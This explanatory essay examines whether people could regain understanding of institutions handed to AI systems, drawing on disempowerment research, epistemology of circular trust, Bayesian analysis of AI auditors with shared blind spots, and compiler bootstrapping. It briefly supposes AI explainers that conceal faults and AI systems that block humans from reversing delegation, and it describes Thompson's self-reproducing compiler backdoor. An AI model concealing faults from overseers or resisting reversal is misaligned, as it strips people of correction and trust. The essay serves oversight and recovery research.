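# Needing an AI system in order to understand it again: circular dependence and recovery

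## The argument that rebuilding understanding of AI would require AI

Bootstrapping dependence means that rebuilding a system, or understanding it again, requires that same system or one descended from it. In ordinary engineering, for example, a power station needs electricity to start, and the machines that make computer chips contain computer chips. Writers on AI risk have raised a newer version, in which people hand an institution over to AI systems, lose track of how it works, and may then need AI to work it out again.

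Suppose that a government's benefits agency relies entirely on AI systems to draft its eligibility rules, apply them to claims and audit the results. Payments arrive on time and complaints are rare. A new minister takes office and wants to know how the agency decides who gets what. The officials who could once have told her have retired, and the agency trained nobody to replace them. The rulebook is now far too long for anyone to read, and it changes every night. Her staff put her question to the system, as they do with every hard question, and it returns a clear, well-organised report within the hour, but she cannot tell whether the report is right.

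The minister lacks comprehension, meaning people's ability to explain, predict and correct what a system does. The agency can still run the system, which is a separate ability, and it may even have kept a human signature on every rule change. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on how people supervise AI agents, points out that someone who understands nothing about an output can still satisfy a procedure that requires only approval or rejection. Its example is a coding agent that asks a person to allow or deny a command when that person has no realistic way to assess the consequences in the time available. So the minister cannot infer from the signatures that anybody understood the rules.

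### The argument in five steps

The case for thinking that the minister is stuck goes like this:

1. People no longer understand the system.
2. Its size and speed put analysis beyond unaided people.
3. The only adequate analyst is the same AI or a relative of it.
4. What such an analyst reports is not independent understanding.
5. So people cannot regain understanding from outside the system.

People could plausibly lose their understanding, and the loss may begin before AI is ready to take over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow decline of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and judgment, without any AI system having to seize power. One of their mechanisms is "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers have less reason to build up human skill in a task once people expect AI to take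 it over. The lack of skill then makes the handover more necessary. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes the harm as a shortage of people who can recognise that a proof is incomplete, or that a formal statement of a problem poses the wrong question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes research in which AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. These sources point to a decline in expertise, but they do not show that it would disappear, and recovery might need only a few people.

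Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". According to *Comprehension Audits*, however, the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts could not follow. If a welfare lawyer can read any one rule in an afternoon, the minister can freeze changes, draw a sample and hire more lawyers. This would be slow and would miss things, but it would not require AI. To show that the task is beyond unaided people, the argument must establish that human readers could not understand the content itself, or the way its parts interact.

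Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), describes something closer to this in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines institutions that steer by measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as a fall in reported crime instead of a fall in actual crime. For a while, people notice when a stand-in goes wrong and patch it. As the system grows more complex, patching becomes too hard for human reasoning and must also be done by trial and error, which again aims at something easy to measure. Christiano presents this as a possible future and gives no measurements of when patching would become too hard.

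The claim that only AI could do the analysis has little argument behind it, given its importance. Kulveit and colleagues come close to stating it when they observe that people can question human officials and hold them to account, whereas AI decision-making may be too complex for meaningful human review, and any review that does happen "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". They also describe a more extreme scenario in which AI drafts and interprets law to suit machines, and citizens live under rules that they cannot understand or navigate without AI assistance. Each point takes up only a sentence or so in a long paper about incentives and power. They do not argue that the reviewing AI must resemble the one under review, or ask whether an older or simpler system would do, or what people could manage alone if decisions were made more slowly. They conclude that humanity might end up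 in a position "from which it is impossible to recover", but for the broader reason that gradual disempowerment may subvert society's usual means of correcting course.

Their list of remedies includes requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to humans, so that people can keep navigating law, institutions and science by themselves. This would protect an agency that adopted the rule in time, but it would do less for a minister who arrived after the understanding had been lost.

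Christiano gives a stronger reason for thinking that the analyst has to be a machine. He uses the term "immune systems" for society's attempts to suppress AI systems that have come to seek influence. These attempts depend on the suppressor having some advantage in knowledge over what it is trying to catch. If machine-learning systems are more sophisticated than people, the immune system must itself be automated, and it is then subject to the same pressure that produced influence-seeking elsewhere. E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes an early version of this regress. A civilisation relies on a Mending Apparatus to repair the Machine that keeps it alive, until the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Christiano's reasoning is strong when the system being studied evades inspection. But a benefits system might be opaque merely because it is big, and if nothing in it works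 against the auditor, the auditor has much less need to match its sophistication.

### Why a report from the AI might not count

People often rely on experts they cannot check, which raises the question of why relying on an AI analyst would be any worse. Kulveit and colleagues themselves compare a future need for AI mediation with the existing need for lawyers to deal with the legal system. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) answers that when a community depends on a human expert, one of its members still understands the subject, and the others can question and contest that person and hold them accountable. When no human understands an AI's output, the community as a whole lacks that understanding. The paper also reports the contrary view, which it attributes to Ortmann, that relying on AI requires only that its reliability be established.

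These positions are closer than they look, because both depend on how people establish that an AI system is reliable. The same paper holds that human checks remain necessary as long as people cannot confirm the reliability and aims of AI systems independently of AI. If the minister's only evidence for the audit system is its own record of its accuracy, Ortmann's condition is also not met. If she has other evidence, she can reasonably rely on the report without following every line of it.

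Step 4 also conflates where an explanation comes from with what supports it. Suppose the report states that the agency refuses claimants who have moved house twice in a year, a pattern that only an AI could have found among millions of decisions. A clerk can still test this explanation without relying on the AI, by pulling fifty files or by submitting pairs of test claims that differ only in the number of moves. Some explanations will be hard to test this way, particularly those that depend on thousands of small factors at once, and for those this objection does not weaken the premise.

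### Loops, seeds and checks

The argument treats two kinds of circular dependence as one. In an operational loop, a system must be running before anyone can rebuild or restart it. The agency is in one if it cannot switch off its AI to study it, because that would stop the payments and shut down its only analyst. In an epistemic loop, people must trust a source to find out whether they can trust it. The minister enters one when she asks the system whether its report is accurate. An institution can be in either loop without the other. For example, a fallback payments office would free the agency from the operational loop but leave the minister just as unsure about the report.

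A seed is anything available from outside an operational loop that recovery can start from, such as a tiny program, a diesel generator or a trained team. The agency's seeds might be a few retired officials, the last rulebook that people wrote, and a box of old paper claims. A restart path is the ordered set of steps from the seeds to the recovered system. The retired officials could apply the old rulebook to a sample of this year's claims, note where their decisions differ from the system's, and investigate the largest differences by hand. One loop in a system does not block every way to start recovery. Whether a given set of seeds is enough can be answered formally, and philosophers have a parallel literature on circular justification.

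An epistemic loop calls for an independent check, which is a test whose errors do not share a cause with the errors of the thing tested. Having several checks does not ensure that they are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that safeguards in general can fail together, even when they look separate, if they rely on the same infrastructure, institutions or information sources. Five AI auditors built on one underlying model may share its blind spot, in which case their agreement gives the minister little more evidence than a single report. A clerk with fifty paper files is less capable than the auditors but provides a better check, because the clerk's errors would not come from that model.

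### Objections to the conclusion

Sienicki and Sienicki also give reason to doubt that people need as much understanding as the argument assumes. On their account, meaningful human agency requires the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, but not an understanding of every component of an infrastructure. People can also intervene without a complete explanation, by setting automatic limits or shutting a process down at a warning sign. The minister could cap the rate of refusals or restore last year's rules while knowing almost nothing about how the present rules work.

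*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) also sets a lower standard for human understanding. Its appropriate targets include a partial but accurate grasp, recognition of where one depends on specialists, and awareness of questions that remain open. Ministers have always had roughly this kind of understanding. If "understanding" in step 5 means a full account of the system, the lower standard considerably weakens that step's conclusion. But the partial grasp does have to be accurate. If it comes entirely from the system's own summaries, it could be wrong in ways that nobody notices, and a cap on refusals could do harm if the refusals were mostly correct. People can regain control of the system before they understand it, but they need some understanding to use that control well for long.

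A separate difficulty lies in the word "cannot". The opening steps describe a condition at a particular time: people do not understand the system, and it is too big for them. The conclusion covers all later times as well. Sienicki and Sienicki keep these apart in their treatment of lost human influence. They write H(t), a value between 0 and 1, for how much effective influence people have at time t. For a hazardous process F, they write Q for the probability of avoiding permanent loss of that influence:

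Q = P(no permanent loss | F)

A low H describes the present and a low Q is a judgment about the future, but neither establishes that an irreversible loss has occurred. According to the paper, that would require the permanent absence of any realistic means of restoration, and failure to recover by a particular date does not prove permanence. H and Q are conceptual shorthand without a calibrated scale, but the distinction between low values and irreversible loss applies directly to comprehension. Someone who claims that the minister can never understand her agency has to explain why retraining staff, slowing the system down and replacing it with something simpler would all remain unfeasible.

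A recovery can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access and still be unable to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Christiano made a stronger claim in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He argued that after enough delegation, people have no other options, the AI system could stop them from reversing course, and almost all of the world's actors, among whom he counts the AI systems, would not want the reversal. Any of these obstacles could stop a minister from recovering control even if she understood her agency perfectly. They are serious, but a recovery that fails because of them is not evidence of bootstrapping dependence.

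In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to gradual scenarios in general, with Kulveit and colleagues as a main target. He argues that the feedback loops in these scenarios only reinforce the danger, and that the scenarios leave little room for feedback that slows things down, organised resistance, or countries with different institutions taking different paths. He points out that people have tended to fight disruptive technology, as the Luddites did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, though he concedes that the direct impact of such episodes was often short-lived.

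Resistance alone does not help the minister much, because a crowd can stop a system without anyone learning how it worked. Divergence between countries is more useful to her. If some countries automate their benefits agencies later, or less completely, they will still have people who know how to run one by hand and can teach others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries which hold back may lose economic ground, leaving the most powerful economies in the places where people have least influence. That is a good objection to restraint as a route to power, but it has less force here because a poor country can still lend its neighbour experienced caseworkers.

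Societies have often corrected themselves and escaped technological traps, but Jedlička does not claim that recovery is assured. He warns against survivorship bias in reading that record and accepts that people could permanently lose control of a cognitively superior AI. He writes throughout about control and conflict, so his examples apply to understanding AI only by extension.

### Blocked, delayed or unverified

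The statement that people "could not recover" their understanding can describe three different outcomes, and each calls for different evidence.

Step 5 is the claim that recovery is blocked, meaning that no restart path leads from the available seeds to comprehension, however much time and money people spend. Showing this would require going through the realistic paths and explaining why each one cannot work. A long record of failure would only be suggestive evidence.

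Recovery is delayed when a path exists but the loop makes it longer or more expensive. The minister freezes the rules, brings back the retired officials, and after three years has an account she can use. The delay is serious for claimants whom the agency wrongly refuses in the meantime. Recovery can also become blocked if an emergency arrives first, because a three-year restart is of little use to a country that has three weeks to respond. Christiano expects that an unrecoverable failure of automated systems would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.

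Recovery is achieved but unverified when people have an account of the system and act on it, but have no independent check of it. The minister's staff might explain the agency fluently and predict its decisions well, even though every explanation and test has passed through AI related to the system under study. They may in fact understand the agency. Checking fifty paper files might settle whether they do, but more time or more reports of the same kind will not.

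## When a circular dependence blocks recovery, in theory

An operational loop in a diagram does not by itself show that recovery is blocked. The diagram may show that an AI system and its monitoring software need each other, but it usually shows only one way of making each part and omits whatever people still have from before the system existed. A short procedure takes account of both omissions and gives a definite answer.

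### The restart rule

The procedure starts from a list of the system's components and every known recipe for each one. A recipe is a set of inputs that together are enough to produce the component. Any one recipe will do, but it works only if all of its inputs are available. The restart rule is then:

1. Begin with the seeds.
2. Add any component that has at least one recipe whose inputs are all available.
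3. Repeat until nothing changes.

Recovery is possible only if the target is in the final set. Computer scientists use the same procedure, under the name of forward chaining, to work out which conclusions follow from a set of facts and rules. In symbols, if S(0) is the set of seeds, each round produces

S(k+1) = S(k) ∪ {x : some recipe for x has all its inputs in S(k)}

and the final set is the first one that a further round leaves unchanged. The order of work does not affect the answer, since adding a component never takes away the chance to add another. The rule gives only a necessary condition, because it ignores time, money and inputs that people use up. A team with one spare part may be able to rebuild either of two machines but not both.

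Suppose the minister's benefits agency goes down overnight. A is the AI operator, which drafts and applies the rules. M is the monitoring software that records what the agency's systems are doing, and D is an index that links each rule to the claims it has decided. H, a team of retired officials and engineers, and O, an older analysis tool the agency used before A, survive outside the system. The recipes are as follows.

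| Component | What can produce it |
|---|---|
| M (monitoring) | A alone, or H together with O |
| D (index) | M |
| A (AI operator) | M together with D |

A needs M, and one way of getting M is to use A, so the two form a loop. With both seeds, the loop does not block recovery. H and O produce M in the first round, M produces D in the second, and M and D produce A in the third. Without O, the team cannot rebuild M, because one recipe requires A and the other requires the missing tool. D needs M, and A needs both M and D, so nothing returns and the final set contains only H, the people who were there at the start.

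Recovery depends on whether some combination of seeds completes a recipe. The same loop is present in both cases, so finding a loop does not show whether recovery is possible. Counting seeds does not show this either, because the team is indispensable when the old tool is available but useless otherwise.

If the rule stops before it reaches the target, every recipe for every missing component must contain at least one missing input, because otherwise the rule would have added that component. An engineer can therefore trace the failure backwards from a missing component to one of its missing inputs, and so on. In a finite system, the trace must either return to a component it has already passed or end at one with no recipe. Without O, the agency's engineer could trace from A to M and back to A, or from A to M to O, which nobody knows how to make again. The circle between A and M became an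 obstacle because O was lost.

The machines that make this year's chips contain chips made in earlier years, by machines that contained still older chips. This chain of dependence runs back to equipment that contained no chips. It looks like a loop only because we use the word "chips" for every generation. It would become a real loop only if every earlier link were gone, leaving no working old chips, no old machines and nobody who could repeat the early steps without them. A surviving link in the middle of the chain is enough to restart from, provided that people can still carry out the steps that follow it.

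An AI system built with the help of an earlier one is also a link in a chain. The history of a technology proves that there was once a way to build it, but the suppliers, materials and skills used then may have since disappeared.

### Three ways for a loop to block recovery

A loop can block recovery because no available seeds complete a recipe that leads into it, as happens to the agency without O. This is the purest case of bootstrapping dependence. Extra money or time helps only if it produces a new seed or a new recipe.

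A path can also exist and be too slow. Suppose that rebuilding M takes 30 days, D takes 10 and A takes 5. The earliest day on which a component can be ready, if people work on separate parts at the same time, is

T(x) = the smallest value, over all recipes for x, of (the recipe's own time + the latest T among its inputs)

with T = 0 for the seeds. M is ready on day 30, D on day 40 and A on day 45. If society can bear only 7 days without the agency, the recovery fails, although the restart rule reports that everything returns. Recovery in this case is merely delayed until someone sets a deadline, after which the delay has the same effect as a block.

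The timings also show which preparations would be worth paying for. Keeping a spare copy of M outside the system would save 30 days but still leave a path of 15 days. Keeping spare copies of both M and D would cut the path to 5 days, which meets the deadline. The agency could instead try to extend the deadline, for example by paying every claimant last month's amount for six or seven weeks while the engineers work. A path can also be too expensive as well as too slow, and costs add up even when jobs run side by side.

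Lost information blocks recovery in a different way. Suppose that D also held the reasons officials gave over the years for making exceptions, and that nobody kept another copy. M can rebuild an index of the rules and claims that still exist, but no recipe produces the reasons. The agency would reopen on day 45, but the minister would never find out why claimants in one district had been treated differently. An archive fire can cause the same kind of loss without circular dependence, but circular dependence makes it more likely when the only backup is inside the system it is meant to restore. The agency might still write new rules on exceptions and run well, so lost information can permanently prevent people from understanding the old system without preventing them from building a successor that they do understand.

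### Trusting a source on its own word

The restart rule doesn't apply to an epistemic loop, because nothing has stopped running. The minister can get another report from the AI whenever she likes, but she lacks a reason to believe it. Philosophers have studied much the same problem for eyesight, memory and testimony.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers how anyone could justify trusting sense perception. The simplest way is a track-record argument: collect a large sample of perceptual beliefs, find that 97% of them were true, and conclude that perception is reliable. But we have to use perception to find out whether they were true. If you report a goldfinch outside the window, I can check by looking for myself or by looking at a photograph, and both rely on sight. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises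 from that source.

Alston calls the track-record argument epistemically circular, meaning that anyone who accepts its premises is already relying in practice on the truth of its conclusion. The argument is not logically circular, since its conclusion is not one of its premises.

He holds that this does not prevent the argument from justifying its conclusion. Suppose people are justified in holding a perceptual belief whenever it arises from experience in the usual way and they have no strong reason to doubt it. They can then be justified in believing the premises without first being justified in believing the general claim that perception is reliable, and they can use the premises to support that claim. Epistemic circularity does make the argument unpersuasive, because someone who rejects perception even in practice has no reason to accept the premises. And anyone who insists on an argument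 for each premise in turn will soon have to use the reliability of perception as a premise. The argument is then logically circular and gives its conclusion no support.

But a believer in crystal balls can produce a track-record argument of exactly the same form. Alston saw this himself. In a 1993 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he admits that showing a source to be reliable if it is reliable offers "a stone instead of bread". In *Against epistemic circularity*, Bondy (2011) argues that an argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion if nobody can tell it apart from a bad one, because evidence for a claim ought to look different if the claim is false. For example, someone with a heavy cold can't learn whether milk is sour by sniffing it, because it smells the same to them either way. In a commentary published with Bondy's paper, Delaplante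 and Alexander reply that he assumes a view of justification that Alston rejects, and that Bondy's standard leads to general scepticism, since a world in which a demon deceived our senses would look just like this one.

For sense perception that is a serious drawback, because people have nothing else to fall back on. The minister is better placed because she still has her eyes, her clerks and some paper files. She can refuse to rely on an AI's report unless it would have looked different if the agency had been faulty, and she can do so without doubting everything else she knows. Alston tolerated circular arguments for basic sources, and an AI system is a basic source for an institution only if every way of testing it depends on the AI.

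Jonathan Vogel's petrol-gauge case, from 2000, involves no sceptic, only a driver called Roxanne who believes whatever her gauge reads. The gauge is reliable, but she has never found out whether it is. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and, because she believes it, that the tank is full. She counts this as a correct reading. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever checking the tank itself. Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, which in its simplest form, as Titelbaum puts it in *Tell Me You Love Me*, is the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight and inductive reasoning are all reliable, so on this view she appears to know that the gauge is reliable, though she has done nothing to earn that knowledge.

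Her procedure could support the gauge but never count against it, so a broken gauge would have passed with the same perfect score. Titelbaum's phrase "no-lose" describes this defect well.

Reliabilists can answer Vogel's argument while keeping much of their view. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that fairly modest restrictions on this sort of reasoning are enough to stop the argument, and that banning it altogether would be a mistake. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* gives an example where a ban would go too far. Accepting that a witness is reliable merely because she says so is dogmatic, but if she gives a long and detailed account, a critical listener can use it to judge her reliability, since she may contradict herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point by Alvin Goldman about eyesight. People would notice if their vision were randomly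 unreliable, because it would produce a mass of inconsistent beliefs, but they might not notice if it were systematically unreliable.

This reply works for Goldman's random errors but not for his systematic ones, and the same is true of AI. Asking the same question in twenty different ways and comparing the answers would let the minister catch an AI that guesses, but not one that misreads a rule the same way every time. Philosophers disagree about how much bootstrapped knowledge to allow, and Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds the attempts to embrace it inadequate.

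Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that the difficulty extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) recounts Cohen's example of a father and son shopping for a red table. The son worries that a table that looks red may be white under red lights. The father answers that it looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. Each step seems acceptable, but the father has dismissed his son's worry far too easily.

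An obvious remedy, requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it, leads to scepticism, because they would have to learn of its reliability from some source, and they would first have to know that source was reliable too. Crispin Wright argues that people have an unearned entitlement to take some sources for granted, since inquiry would otherwise be impossible. That may hold for perception and memory, but it is hard to extend to an AI explainer that people did without a few years earlier.

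In *Easy knowledge*, Markie (2005) replies to Cohen while keeping the idea that a source can give us knowledge before we have proved it reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that circular arguments are faulty because they cannot convince a doubter, and that a person who uses one need not have made any mistake about the evidence. This fits the furniture shop, where the father's argument does not address his son's doubt, but not Roxanne's case, where nobody doubts the gauge and her procedure still seems worthless. Both cases seem hopeless only if the people in them refuse to consult anything else. In practice, father and son could carry the table to a window, and Roxanne could fill the tank from a can of known size.

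Michael Bergmann tried in 2004 to separate harmful from harmless circular reasoning. He calls it malignant when the person doubts the source, or ought to, and benign otherwise. For instance, a doubt about colour vision undermines all of one's beliefs about colour, so one cannot use those beliefs to remove the doubt. In an example that Bondy quotes from Bergmann's later book, a juror who doubts a witness named Hank hears that Hank has called himself trustworthy and declares the matter settled, which is obviously bad reasoning.

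Bondy objects that the absence of doubt makes no difference. He imagines a trusting juror who has never questioned Hank's reliability and begins to wonder what reasons he has to believe in it. Hank's description of himself still gives the juror no reason. Bondy also notes that Bergmann's distinction has the odd consequence that a sceptic could acquire justified beliefs by becoming less reflective. On that view, a minister who stopped worrying about her AI would be in a better position to rely on its reports about itself.

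Delaplante and Alexander answer with a variation in which Hank, asked for directions in the street, warns that he is bad at giving them. Most people would then trust his directions less. If a source's negative report about itself counts as evidence, they suggest, a positive one might count for something too. Both sides can be right, depending on how often an unreliable source would give the same positive report. The philosopher Thomas Reid thought it absurd to ask a man whether he was honest, since he would say yes in either case, and so his answer would carry no information. But if a faulty source would sometimes reveal its faults, a favourable report is some evidence that the source is reliable, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated.

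### What shared error does to the evidence

In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) argues that Bayesian tools can solve some of the most pressing problems for reliabilism. These tools, the mathematics of how evidence should change a probability, also help with AI explainers. Suppose that before any inspection there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious fault. An AI explainer that flags 90% of faulty systems, and 5% of sound ones by mistake, inspects the system and gives the all-clear.

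Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 have a fault and 900 do not. The explainer clears 10 of the faulty ones and 855 of the sound ones. The chance that a cleared system has a fault is therefore

P(fault | all-clear) = 10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

which is a substantial improvement on 10%. Now suppose that the explainer comes from the same family as the system it inspects, and that both make some of the same mistakes. The operator misreads a rule about shared housing, for example, and so does the explainer, which compares the agency's decisions with its own reading and finds nothing wrong. On faults of this kind the explainer is blind. It flags them no more often than it flags sound systems, which is 5% of the time.

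| Faults to which the explainer is blind | Faulty systems cleared, out of 100 | Sound systems cleared, out of 900 | Chance of a fault after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Half | 52.5 | 855 | 5.8% |
| All | 95 | 855 | 10% |

If the explainer is totally blind to faults, the minister learns nothing from its report, however fluent it is. An explainer that actively concealed every fault would be slightly worse than useless, since its all-clear would raise the chance of a fault to about 10.5%.

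In this calculation, shared error removes the evidence, whether or not the dependence is circular. The figure would still fall to 1.2% with an explainer descended from the system under study, if that explainer happened not to share the system's errors. An explainer from a different company would leave it at 10% if both companies had trained their models on the same misleading documents. Researchers have begun to measure how far the errors of real models overlap.

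Adding more explainers helps little when they share a blind spot. If a second explainer had no blind spot and made its errors independently of the first, two all-clears would lower the chance of a fault to about 0.12%. But if five explainers are all blind to the same half of the faults, five all-clears leave it at about 5.3%, and adding more such explainers cannot lower it further. Suppose instead that one half-blind explainer is followed by a clerk with paper files, who catches only 40% of faults but does so equally often inside and outside the blind spot, and raises false alarms 5% of the time. All-clears from both lower the chance of a fault to about 3.7%. The clerk therefore helps more than four additional half-blind explainers would, despite being a much weaker inspector than any of them.

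A related AI system's report of a fault is also stronger evidence than its report that there is none. When an explainer that is blind to half the faults flags one, the chance of a fault rises from 10% to about 51%, somewhat below the 67% it would reach without the blind spot. An institution could therefore sensibly use related AI systems to search for faults while giving little weight to their assurances that there are none.

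The circularity returns if the minister relies on the explainer's own account of its past successes to learn that it catches 90% of faults and how large its blind spot is. She would then be doing what Roxanne did with her gauge. She needs cases where people know the answer by some other means, such as faults that engineers have planted or claims that a court has already decided. Uncertainty about the size of the blind spot also limits what she can learn from an all-clear. If she thinks the explainer is equally likely to be blind to every fault or to none, a single all-clear brings her to the same 5.8% as if she knew it was blind to half.

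### Steps 2 to 4 of the argument, tested

The restart rule can include people's understanding of the agency as another component with its own recipes. Step 2 claims that the system is beyond unaided people. That may well be true, but because it covers only unaided people, it rules out the recipe in which people study the agency without tools and not the one that combines the team with the old analysis tool.

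Step 3 has a much larger effect, because it rules out every recipe that doesn't include the same AI or a relative of it. Even so, there is no operational block while the AI is running, because the one input every remaining recipe needs is available. A block occurs only if the AI has failed, nobody has kept a copy or an older version that still works, and step 3 is right about all the other recipes. An institution can prevent this combination fairly cheaply by storing old versions and keeping the equipment and people needed to run them.

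But stored relatives solve only the operational problem. They prepare a government for an outage, but may do nothing about a mistake that all of the models share. Suppose that the old tool O is an ancestor of A, and that A inherited its misreading of the housing rule from O. The team can use O to bring the agency back in 45 days, but a check with O will wrongly find that the restored system treats shared housing correctly. An old model's close resemblance to the lost one makes it a convenient seed, but is also a reason to distrust it as a check.

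For the epistemic loop, step 3 must mean that the AI has become a basic source in Alston's sense, so that people cannot test it without using it. This is a stronger claim than that only an AI could have found a certain pattern. The clerk's paired test claims about moving house show that the AI is not a basic source for that question, though it may still be one for others.

Independence comes in degrees in the calculation, but step 4 treats it as something a report either has or lacks. An all-clear lowers the risk from 10% to 1.2% if the explainer shares none of the system's errors, and still lowers it to 5.8% if the explainer shares half of them. The premise is fully correct only if the explainer can detect none of the system's errors. A defender of the argument can reply that nobody will know which of these situations they are in. That is fair if the only evidence about the explainer comes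 from the explainer itself, but not once people have some cases with known answers.

A clerk can provide those cases in a benefits agency, because the agency decides claims one at a time and a person can judge a single claim. The clerk does not need to know where the blind spot is, since a random sample of decisions will include some inside it. The argument is much harder to answer when people cannot judge even one output without help, as might happen with a long proof, a new drug target or the design of the next AI system. Sampling then provides no known answers, and people cannot tell how large the blind spot is unless they find another test, such as waiting to see whether the drug works.

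## Rebuilding self-compiling compilers from small seeds

Programmers have dealt with both kinds of loop for decades, because many of the compilers they rely on depend on themselves. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people write and can read, into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. The designers of a new programming language usually write its first compiler in an older language. They often then write another compiler in the new language and compile it with the first. The new compiler is self-hosting, meaning that it is written in the language it compiles, so anyone who wants to build it needs a working copy. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022) give OCaml, Haskell, Scala and Rust as examples.

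Developers handle this operational loop by distributing an executable of a slightly older version along with the source code. Nobody notices the loop in ordinary use because working copies are everywhere. But Courant and colleagues call the executable opaque because, unlike with the source code, nobody can in practice inspect its contents or see what changed between versions.

### A flaw that is absent from the source code

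In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed why this opacity matters. *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* (Jansen, 2025) summarises his argument. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it detects when it is compiling its own source code and adds the alteration to the new executable. The attacker then removes every trace of the alteration from the source. A developer who reads the source finds nothing wrong, but compiling it with the altered executable produces another altered executable. The flaw passes to every later version that developers build this way, and it can insert further flaws into other programs.

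Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that even a complete analysis of the source code would miss such a flaw. Wheeler traces the idea to Karger and Schell, who examined the security of the Multics operating system in 1974. They warned that a trap door in its PL/I compiler could maintain itself through recompilation, because the compiler was itself written in PL/I.

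Courant and colleagues know of working demonstrations but not of any real attack. Honest mistakes have survived in the same way, though rarely. Developers told Courant and colleagues of two, one in a small version of the language Scheme and one in an early version of Caml, from which OCaml descends. Such mistakes are a closer parallel than attacks to the housing rule that the agency's AI misread. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) extends the concern about attacks from single compilers to all the software in a Linux distribution.

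Several people can check an executable by compiling the same source code and comparing their results. Reproducible builds make this possible by ensuring that the same source always gives exactly the same executable. The comparison reveals when a distributor's executable does not match the published source. But if everyone starts with the same altered compiler, everyone gets the same altered result, as Courtès (2022) explains. Matching results therefore don't show that the compiler is sound, just as agreement among five AI explainers doesn't show that their explanation is correct if they all have the same blind spot.

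In *Thoughts on bootstrapping GHC*, Breitner (2018) distinguishes reproducible builds from bootstrappable ones, which start from source code and use few or no ready-made executables. Reproducible builds help him trust programs other people built, and bootstrappable builds help him trust programs he built himself.

### From 357 bytes to 22,000 packages

Guix is a Linux distribution, a complete operating system whose developers aim to build all of its software from source. According to Courtès, they began with about 250 MiB of ready-made executables, including GCC, the standard C compiler on Linux. In Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), they announced that they had reduced the root of the collection to a 357-byte program. More than 22,000 packages now depend on it.

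The 357-byte program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring any comments. For example, it converts "58" to one byte, which an x86 processor treats as an instruction to fetch a value from memory. The source code for hex0 is written in the same format, with a comment beside each instruction, so a person can check all 357 bytes against the comments without a compiler.

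From there, each tool is written in a language that an earlier tool can already handle:

| Stage | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 and hex2 | Accept a more compact notation and join pieces of a program together |
| M0 | Translates simple assembly language, which uses names for instructions |
| cc_x86 and M2-Planet | Compile a limited form of the C language |
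| Mes and MesCC | Mes runs programs in Scheme, and MesCC, a Scheme program, compiles C |
| TinyCC | Compiles much more of C |
| GCC 2.95.3, later GCC 4.9.4 | Old versions of the standard compiler, which lead to the current one |

Mes makes it possible to get from very simple tools to ordinary ones. It consists of about 5,000 lines of C, plain enough for M2-Planet, a limited compiler, to compile. Besides a C compiler, building GCC requires a command shell and a set of standard utilities, which people normally compile with GCC. The Guix developers avoided this second circular dependency with Gash, a shell written in Scheme.

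The builds still depend on more than the 357-byte seed, hex0. They need a 25 MiB copy of Guile, a Scheme system, to run the steps, so anyone who trusts the result must also trust an opaque program over 70,000 times the size of hex0. The chain also excluded the hardware and the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the machine while the build runs.

The developers say people once thought the full-source bootstrap was impossible. Courtès says more cautiously that many considered it unrealistic a few years before it happened. People who knew these systems well had misjudged whether a restart path existed, or at least whether anyone would complete one. Their mistake is a reason for caution about step 3 of the AI argument, the claim that no other path exists, which rests on much less experience. It is only a small reason, because projects that prove doubters wrong get more attention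 than those that fail.

The Guix project also notes that the developers of the GNU tools, the family of software that includes GCC, had worked out much of how to build their programs this way in the early 1990s. The people who tried to do it again found that much of the practice had been forgotten. Meanwhile, new versions had made the path longer by adding new loops. GCC began to require a C++ compiler in 2013, and the standard C library began to require Python in 2018. Neither change caused trouble for ordinary users, who already had both.

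Recovering the practice took years but needed few people. According to Guix, the community had two people six years before the announcement, and its chat channel had around 100 by the time of the announcement. The NLnet Foundation paid for some of the work.

StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping* describes a later toolchain that follows a similar route, from a 181-byte hex0 program through Mes and TinyCC to GCC 13. It claims that this removes Thompson's attack entirely, which is too strong for any build that runs on a kernel and processor from elsewhere. Its more useful claim is that people have reproduced the same 181 bytes with very different tools on several Linux distributions. If so, they can check the seed independently as well as read it.

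### Booting from the seed

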